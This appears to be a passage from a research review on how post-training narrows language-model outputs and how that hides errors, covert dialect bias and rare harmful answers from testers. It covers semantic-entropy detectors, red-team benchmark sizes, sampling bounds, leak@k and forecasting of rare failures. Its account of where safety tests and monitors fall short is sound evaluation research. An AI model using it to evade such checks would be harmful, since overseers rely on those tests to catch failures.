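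RL-Zero is some evidence against the view that reward maximisation quickly collapses a model's outputs. Its versions were trained without a KL penalty, the condition that Sinha and colleagues analyse, yet they kept most of their diversity. Two versions that trained for longer were no less varied than their counterparts on summaries, stories and open-ended questions. The feedback loop may need more training to matter, or stronger rewards on these tasks. RL-Zero was also much less reliable than the finished Think model. It solved 50 to 61 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, on the first attempt, while Think solved 93 per cent.

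The loss of diversity varied greatly by task. The finished Think model kept 62 per cent of the base model's diversity on geometry problems but 20 per cent on one set of news summaries. On PRISM, which includes contested questions about values, both finished models kept 22 per cent.

The trained models mostly lost variety of meaning. Across all tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the effective number of distinct answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording often increased. On PRISM, the length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 in the Think model, which phrased similar content in many different ways. On arithmetic, variety of wording fell too, from 0.45 to 0.32.

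The loss of variety in meaning also differed between models. On PRISM, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they implied one another, while the Instruct model's answers no longer did. However, the contradictions may just be incoherence.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

Some variety is lost because the model stops making many different mistakes, which is the purpose of the training. The embedding distances that Karouzos and colleagues calculated for correct answers alone help separate this effect from other narrowing. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a response follows formatting rules, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming exercises.

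| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall also found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval came from wrong programs, whereas on IFEval almost all of it came from the model obeying the rules in fewer ways. Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different shares in their text. For MBPP they report 38 per cent, but the scores in their table imply about 62 per cent for the Instruct model and 65 per cent for Think.

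These shares are rough. A question counts towards the correct-only score only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, and the base model did so on fewer questions, probably the easier ones. The results also depend on the measure. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average distance fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in the Instruct model, so its correct programs were more alike in structure.

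The same separation is harder to make for safety training than for arithmetic, because deciding which of a model's replies to a delicate question were worth keeping takes judgement rather than an answer key.

### The first words of an answer

Yang and colleagues studied where in an answer the narrowing occurs, mainly by comparing base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Post-training reduced the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of two to five overall. The drop was steepest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

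Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the base model already contains narrow paths, where its probabilities are concentrated on a few continuations. In their view, post-training mostly makes the model start with a stock word such as "Sure", which leads into one of these paths.

In one experiment, a base model, Llama-3-70B, wrote answers, and whenever its most probable next word had a low probability, a much smaller post-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, supplied one word before the base model continued. Most of these interventions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. The base model's parameters had not changed, so it must already have been capable of the narrower distribution.

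The result fits the hypothesis, but it could also have another explanation. The small model supplied words exactly where the base model's next word was uncertain, and choosing any word at those points may narrow what follows, whether or not the word is in the style of a chatbot.

In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's answer with random tokens. The branching factor jumped in both base and post-trained models, then fell again as the model continued. The concentration therefore depends partly on the text so far, and unusual text can temporarily undo it.

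Their comparison of training stages agrees only partly with the Olmo 3 results. On story writing with the older OLMo 2 models, imitation reduced the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, imitation reduced it by 15 per cent and DPO by 26 per cent. In a third set of models, imitation lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, lowered it to about 2.17. A variant of DPO that kept collecting preferences on the model's newest outputs preserved more of the spread. There seems to be no general rule about which stage narrows outputs most, so a developer would have to measure it for each model.

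### Whether a different prompt can bring the variety back

If the lost answers are still in the model, it might be possible to recover them without retraining. Changing the sampling settings has little effect, though, when the model's probability is concentrated on a few outputs. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed the top-p cut-off on science and engineering exam questions. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter base model fell by 19 per cent in relative terms, and that of its post-trained version by only 3 per cent. The falls were larger for the smaller models, at 31 and 20 per cent.

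Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a model after training. The only such change they tested on post-trained models was switching off the Think models' written reasoning, so that they answered at once. This made little difference on most tasks. On arithmetic, for example, the finished model's embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without.

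On summaries of Reddit posts, however, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. On one of the two sets of news summaries, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The summaries also got worse. On that news set, an AI judge preferred the model's version to a reference summary 98 per cent of the time with reasoning, but only 50 per cent without it. Some of the added variety probably came from this drop in quality, but their claim that nothing recovered is still too strong.

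Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt instead. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses and their probabilities, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They tested it on poem continuation with successive versions of Tulu 3, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's diversity score was 45.4 per cent. When asked for one poem in the ordinary way, the model scored 20.8 per cent after imitation training and 10.8 per cent after DPO, which is 23.8 per cent of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the model after DPO kept 66.8 per cent of the base model's score.

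The two findings are compatible because they concern different output distributions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled repeated answers to the same request and found that their distribution stayed narrow. Zhang and colleagues asked for a list instead, which lets the model make each item differ from the ones before it. The parameters are the same in both cases. The distribution for an ordinary request can therefore be collapsed while the model can still produce many of the missing answers, which is what suppression, rather than removal, would look like.

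The 66.8 per cent figure comes from one family of models and one task, and it measures how varied the poems were, but not whether the base model would have written the same ones. A simpler test gives better evidence on that point. Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. In response to ordinary requests, the model kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas.

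It is also unclear how much asking for probabilities adds to variety. Human judges rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with ordinary requests, 2.93 when the model was asked for a list and 3.01 when it was also asked for probabilities, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, a list without probabilities averaged 2.76, barely above the 2.74 for ordinary requests, while verbalized sampling, which adds the probabilities, reached 3.06.

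Prompting can recover harmless variety without bringing back harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues report that their method did not make models less safe. The three-response example suggests why this is possible. At β = 0.1, training cut the probability of B by less than half but cut that of H by a factor of more than 13,000, so a prompt that restored B to its old share could still leave H very rare.

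## How uniform answers hide errors and bias from tests

Some of the variety that post-training removes is useful to testers. A model without a reliable answer to a question often gives different answers on different attempts, and a well-known method for catching mistakes relies on this disagreement. If training makes the model repeat one wrong answer, the mistake becomes harder to detect and may become more common.

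### Asking the same question many times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch false claims that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Their method has three steps:

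1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, in the simplest version from the share of answers in each.

The semantic entropy is 0.67 if six answers name G12C and four name G12D, and zero if all ten agree. A high value is a warning, and a system can decline to answer any question whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

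The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning value than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. All the models had been through post-training, so post-training does not always ruin the method.

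Farquhar and colleagues state that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* omits this limitation when it describes semantic entropy as ready for use as a safety gate in clinics and treats an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree.

Agreement between samples is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to vary, and preference training can make them vary less without teaching the model anything false. Suppose a base model gives one wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time. The chance that ten samples are all wrong is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so the samples will almost always disagree. Now suppose raters can't tell which answer is right, but training on their preference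 for familiar text raises both probabilities to the fourth power, as in the earlier example where α was three times β. After rescaling, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.84, and the chance that all ten samples are wrong rises to 16 per cent, or to 84 per cent if the exponent is ten.

### How often all the answers agree

Liu measured how often real answers are this uniform, using 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Qwen3-14B, with its parameters rounded to save memory, gave ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, with a limit of 40 tokens.

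When Liu grouped the answers by character overlap, all ten fell into one group on 40 per cent of the questions. Grouping by embeddings raised this to 79 per cent. On 322 questions, the answers formed several groups by character overlap (3.3 on average) but only one by embeddings. Answers that form a single group can still be correct. When Liu asked another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, it correctly replied all ten times that they pass through harmlessly. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, it sometimes gave the popular misquotation, "The British are coming!", and sometimes the historical version about "the Regulars".

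In the experiment, 40 per cent of questions had only a single group of answers. On these questions, semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because a single group always has an entropy of zero. Right and wrong answers therefore get the same warning value, and every comparison is a tie.

Token entropy, averaged along the greedy answer, can still differ between those questions. It scored 0.603, which is a weak signal because it means a wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a right one only about 60 per cent of the time. Over all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy scored 0.548. Another sampling method, which compares the greedy answer with five samples, scored 0.588, and the difference from token entropy was not statistically significant. The labels were also noisy. A small Llama model labelled the answers as right or wrong, and on a subset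 of 175 questions its labels agreed with the benchmark's reference answers 77 per cent of the time.

Token entropy was more useful for arithmetic. On 500 GSM8K problems it scored 0.724, and discarding the half of the answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. But answer length scored higher, at 0.849, because the model's wrong answers tended to be longer.

### What the training contributed

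To find out whether post-training caused the uniformity, Liu compared models' answers to the first 200 questions before and after post-training. The groups in the table depend on character overlap.

| Model and training | Questions with one group | Average groups among ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
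| Mistral-7B after imitation | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B after imitation and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after all stages (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The difference between the two Qwen models is large, and their parameters were rounded in the same way. But the effect varies widely between model families. Among other post-trained models, LLaMA-3.2-3B gave answers that all fell into one group on 5.5 per cent of questions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct did so on 1.0 per cent. With the Tulu 3 recipe, which used different preference data and added reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, this happened on only 0.5 per cent of questions.

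Liu concludes that DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, drives the collapse, but the evidence is thin. In the Zephyr line, the percentages correspond to zero, three and eight of the 200 questions, and the average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage. In the Tulu 3 line, the average rose after imitation training. Qwen showed the largest effect, but its developers have not released a version from between the two stages, so the effect can't be attributed to either one.

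The results also depend on how answers are grouped. Mistral-7B-Instruct looks almost unaffected when answers are compared by character overlap, but on a set of 50 questions, grouping by embedding put all its answers in a single group 78 per cent of the time. Another rule might therefore considerably change the apparent differences between model families.

Grouping answers by mutual implication, as Farquhar and colleagues did, left only 6 to 9 per cent of the 200 Qwen questions with a single group. Semantic entropy was still close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.51. More than 90 per cent of the questions had several groups, so most of this failure must have had a cause other than uniform answers, although Liu takes it as further evidence that they are the problem. The classifier may have separated answers that agreed, or the model may have leaned towards the same misconceptions without repeating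 them every time. Semantic entropy did better, at 0.64, on answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

The comparison between base and post-trained models is also limited because it measured variety rather than error detection. If a base model's ten answers fell into nine groups on nearly every question, a detector would also have little basis for identifying errors.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared detection on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 1,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew 12 answers per question from each version, either by asking the question 12 times in one wording or by asking it twice in each of six wordings. Their detector measured how widely the answers' embeddings were spread.

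| AUROC | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Detection was clearly worse in the chat model. Rewording the question barely changed detection in the base model but closed about half of the gap for the chat model. Some of the chat model's uncertainty therefore remained, but it appeared when the wording changed rather than when the same wording was repeated. A tester limited to a fixed number of answers would do better to spread them across paraphrases. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, slightly above the 0.835 from 12 answers to one wording.

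The narrowing may not explain the whole gap in Llama 2, because each model's score depends on its own mistakes. If chat training removed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, detection would look worse even if the answers stayed as varied.

### Why base models are better calibrated

Researchers have also studied whether the level of agreement among a model's answers matches the chance that the most common answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question and treated the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, then the most common answer is right for, for example, 70 per cent of the questions where the model's confidence is 70 per cent.

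In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. If a base model is 70 per cent confident on a group of questions but right on 60 per cent, lowering the probability of its top answers there would reduce its loss. Training therefore tends to make that correction, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. Imitation training uses the same loss, but preference training and reinforcement learning do not, so they do not necessarily correct overconfidence.

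Their comparison of three models from the Mistral-7B line fits this account. The version trained with DPO was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only imitation training were better. This is stronger evidence against DPO than Liu's counts of three and eight questions. But poor calibration can also occur without post-training. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

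Post-training can reduce mistakes and worsen calibration at the same time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on average, but the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1 per cent. Adding the chat template increased this calibration error by another 2.7 per cent.

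Confidence scores can still help detect errors when a model is overconfident. If the scores are ten points too high on every question, the model's right answers still rank above its wrong ones. When both reach 100 per cent, the scores no longer distinguish them.

### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the wrong answers that reach this ceiling. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy output and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all gave the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. In nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. As a result, repeated sampling misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

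Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors of four models, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Its score can fall below chance because some right answers vary between samples and so have higher entropy than an error that never varies. As with Liu's single groups, much of this gap follows from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They didn't test any base models, so their results don't show that post-training created these errors.

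A small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B did better, scoring 0.79 on that model's self-consistent errors about science. Adding a classifier that read the same answers through a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, raised the score to 0.87. A second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

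### Bias that shows only between prompts

Repeating a question helps even less with bias, which is often a difference between a model's answers to two prompts. Suppose a model recommends work as a guard to everyone who writes in one dialect and as a professor to everyone who writes in another. The answers to each prompt are identical, so their entropy is zero, but the model treats the two groups differently. A tester can only see this by comparing the answers to the two prompts.

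Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using models that are now old. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, plus separate sets of unmatched tweets. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. To measure overt stereotypes, they asked the models directly about African Americans.

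They then compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The scores below are the average favourability of the adjectives most strongly associated with each group, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: African Americans named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

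The overt associations became much more favourable, while the covert ones did not change significantly. A test that names the group would show a large improvement but not detect the remaining covert associations. These also affected decisions. Across the models Hofmann and colleagues tested, the conviction rate in hypothetical trials was 68.7 per cent when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English.

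The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-3.5 differed from GPT-3 in other ways too. Hofmann and colleagues compared the probabilities of chosen words across prompts, which shows a gap between stated and revealed judgements. They didn't measure output diversity, so their results don't show whether either set of answers had become more uniform.

In their view, the gap exists because developers know to look for overt racism, and because common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The reward models may add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on African American Language texts, by 4 per cent on average, and often scored those texts below equivalents in mainstream English. This evidence is indirect, because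 giving low scores to responses written in a dialect is not the same as producing negative judgements about the people who speak it.

### Word associations and the meaning of "black"

Psychologists use association tests to find biases that people do not report, and researchers have adapted these tests for language models. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but showed bias on the adapted tests. This result again shows a gap between answers to two kinds of question, but it does not measure how diverse the answers are.

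In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to match the words itself. Post-training cut the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. On implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score about 50 per cent, the share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent.

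Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they did not measure diversity either. Narrowing the output distribution would not be enough to produce their result, because it makes the most probable answer more probable without changing which answer that is. For the share of biased answers to rise this much under greedy decoding, post-training must have changed the most probable answer on many prompts.

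Their explanation is that the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so nothing triggers its safety training. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, only 38.5 per cent of answers were biased. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, replacing the internal activity for the two words with activity recorded from a prompt about race lowered the share of biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

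These experiments support the explanation, but they also make it harder to read the 91.4 per cent figure as evidence of racial bias. If the model takes the words as colours, linking black with guilt may reflect colour symbolism rather than a judgement about Black people. The experiments show more clearly that the benefit of the safety training depended on whether the model represented the subject as race.

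### Whether newer models still have the gap

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the dialect comparison to housing judgements and to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found covert bias linked both to race and to the prestige of the language variety. Like Hofmann and colleagues, they looked for it in the models' probabilities, because auditing only the generated text can miss it.

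The format of the test can also hide bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) measured how strongly models linked stereotypical traits to tweets with the same intent in two dialects. The bias was greater when models received both tweets together than one at a time. Extra fairness training reduced the average gap for some traits in the one-at-a-time test, but the improvement did not hold consistently in the side-by-side test. Bias also grew when the prompt named the dialects, and it remained pronounced after safety training. This doesn't fit the simple account that training removes overt bias and leaves only covert bias.

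*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that alignment training teaches models to state the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives their decisions. This is too strong as a general rule. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), three commercial models answered with high accuracy and almost no bias, even when questions signaled a person's group through characteristics instead of naming it. *ImplicitBBQ* measured accuracy and the direction of errors, not how varied the answers were.

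A model that scores well on one kind of question may not score well on another. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared explicit and implicit bias within the same models, using seven types of task and nine kinds of social division, including caste and political party. It found that stereotyping depended on the task.

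## Estimating rare failures by repeated sampling

When a failure is easy to recognise, such as a leaked phone number, a tester mainly needs to know its probability. Greedy decoding gives almost no information about that. It can produce the same refusal from a model that refuses a request 99.9999 per cent of the time and from one that refuses it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise complies.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) applied several unlearning methods to a small model and drew 1,024 answers to one question about a fictitious author. Some methods had identical leakage scores under greedy decoding, but their sampled answers leaked to clearly different degrees.

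### The highest failure rate that the samples allow

Suppose a tester draws n answers and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. For 300 samples it is 0.99 per cent. At any higher rate, the test would have found a failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so the tester can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence.

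The Clopper–Pearson upper bound extends this to tests that do find failures. After f failures in n samples, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing f or fewer failures is exactly 5 per cent. Three failures in 300 samples give an observed rate of 1 per cent and an upper bound of 2.6 per cent. The calculation assumes independent draws from the same distribution, but nothing about the shape of that distribution. Over many tests, the bound falls below the true rate at most 5 per cent of the time.

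| Samples without a failure | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 15 |

The last row matches the harmful response H in the earlier three-response example, which had a probability of 0.000015 after training with β = 0.1. A tester would need about 200,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing H at least once, but it would occur about 15 times in a million uses. This problem is older than language models, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work to support the point that demonstrating very small failure probabilities takes very many trials.

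The bound doesn't depend on how varied the answers are. Whether a tester sees 300 copies of one stock refusal or 300 different refusals, a failure rate of about 1 per cent is still possible. The tester has no extra statistical reason for confidence when the refusals are identical, though the repetition may feel reassuring.

The bound depends on what the tester sampled at random. Sampling 300 answers to one prompt bounds the failure rate for that prompt, while sampling one answer to each of 300 random prompts bounds the average rate over the population of prompts. Some prompts may have a much higher rate than the average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the second kind of bound to public safety tests. A model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, could still have a failure rate of 0.57 per cent. A model with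 a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59 per cent chance of producing no failures on the test. The largest of the eight test suites has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

Advice about how many samples to draw per prompt often concerns fairly common failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three, because the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for only 92.5 per cent of prompts. But a majority verdict labels a prompt safe even if the model complies nine times out of 20. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates stabilise after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. But an estimate that stays at zero for 50 samples can look stable even though the true rate could still be 5.8 per cent.

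### The expected worst of k answers

The failure rate of a single answer understates the risk from a user who can ask again. Leak@k, the measure that Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced alongside their bus example, is the expected worst score among k sampled answers. Each answer gets a leakage score S from 0 to 1, and

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)].

If every score is either 0 or 1 and an answer leaks with probability p, this is the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

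A tester does not know p, and using the observed share of leaks in its place makes this formula's result too low on average. The result rises more slowly as p increases, so overestimating p raises it less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing n answers, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that leak. Any k of the n answers form a fair set of k independent draws. Whether such a set contains a leak is therefore an unbiased estimate of leak@k, though a noisy one. Averaging over all possible sets keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces the noise. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) of them avoid every leak, so the average is

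1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose a tester draws ten answers, one of them leaks, and k is 5. There are 252 possible sets of five answers, and 126 of them leave out the leaking one, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Putting the observed share of 0.1 into the simple formula instead gives 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. A tester who drew only five answers and took the worst would also be right on average, but would always report either 0 or 1.

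The same counting works for graded scores. For any threshold, it gives the probability that the worst of k answers reaches that threshold, and adding up these probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the expected worst score. If the scores in ascending order are s₁ to sₙ, and s₀ = 0, the estimate is

Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · (1 − C(j − 1, k)/C(n, k)), summed over j from 1 to n.

If nine answers score 0.2 and one scores 1, with k = 5, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

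An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If none of 200 answers leaks, the estimate of leak@128 is zero. But the 95 per cent upper bound on p is then 1.5 per cent, and if p were that high, 128 answers would have an 85 per cent chance of including at least one leak. A leak@k of zero is therefore hard to interpret without a confidence bound, especially when k is close to n. A high leak@k is also hard to interpret without a comparison with the never-trained control.

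### Measurements on treated models

Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound for answers that either leak or do not, and add three bounds for graded scores. The first limits the probability that an answer scores above a threshold x. It takes the observed share of answers above x and adds a margin of

ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

where α is the accepted chance of error. The other two limit the mean and the standard deviation of the score, using a similar margin.

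The bound for thresholds holds for every threshold x at once, which makes it much looser. With their settings of 1,024 samples and α = 0.01, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the bound is 4.7 per cent even if no answer exceeds the threshold. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can use the Clopper–Pearson bound instead and get 0.45 per cent from the same answers.

Scholten and colleagues applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have lost this knowledge, but for 38 per cent of the questions the upper bound on the leakage rate was above 10 per cent.

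A small sample can make an upper bound high, but that is unlikely to be the reason here. At the usual 1,024 samples per question, the bound exceeds 10 per cent only if about 80 answers leak. The test had no control model that had not been trained on the books, so it does not show how many of these leaks a model could have produced by guessing. On the other hand, the test's top-p setting of 0.9 could have hidden some leaks.

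They also sampled Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, drawing 1,024 answers to each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public safety test. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be toxic. Greedy decoding generally made the models look robust. But the sampled answers were more toxic on average for all three models, and the leakage bounds showed that none was robust under sampling.

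These models were small, and the results date from 2024. Later tests also found rare failures in newer models, but did not repeat the comparison with greedy decoding on the same tasks. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports some safety failures in every model tested. One model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, failed about 5.5 per cent of the time even at a temperature of zero, although a few prompts that nearly always fail could produce this average.

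*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated error rates on school arithmetic, using a million evaluations per estimate. On one type of problem, the estimate was 0.025 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.033 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An ordinary test of 300 samples would have a 91 per cent chance of finding no errors in the Gemini model. A newer model can therefore look perfect in a test of the usual size, although the errors measured here were mistakes rather than harmful answers.

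### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Deployed models can receive billions of queries a day, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to address this by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that produced only refusals in a test has an elicitation probability, and the highest probabilities in the test help predict the highest ones in a larger set of queries.

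They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that among the highest scores, the share of queries above ψ follows

ln(share) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They forecast the worst query among n by finding the score at which the share is 1/n and converting that score back to a probability.

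For example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.01. The values of −ln p are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied −ln p by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 3.07 and 2.05, which give forecast probabilities of 4.6 per cent for the worst query in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

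Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude 3 and 3.5 models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

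Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate even tiny probabilities directly from token probabilities, without sampling, but this left out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75 per cent of the time when predicting whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

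Besides the risk from the worst query, small risks add up across many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

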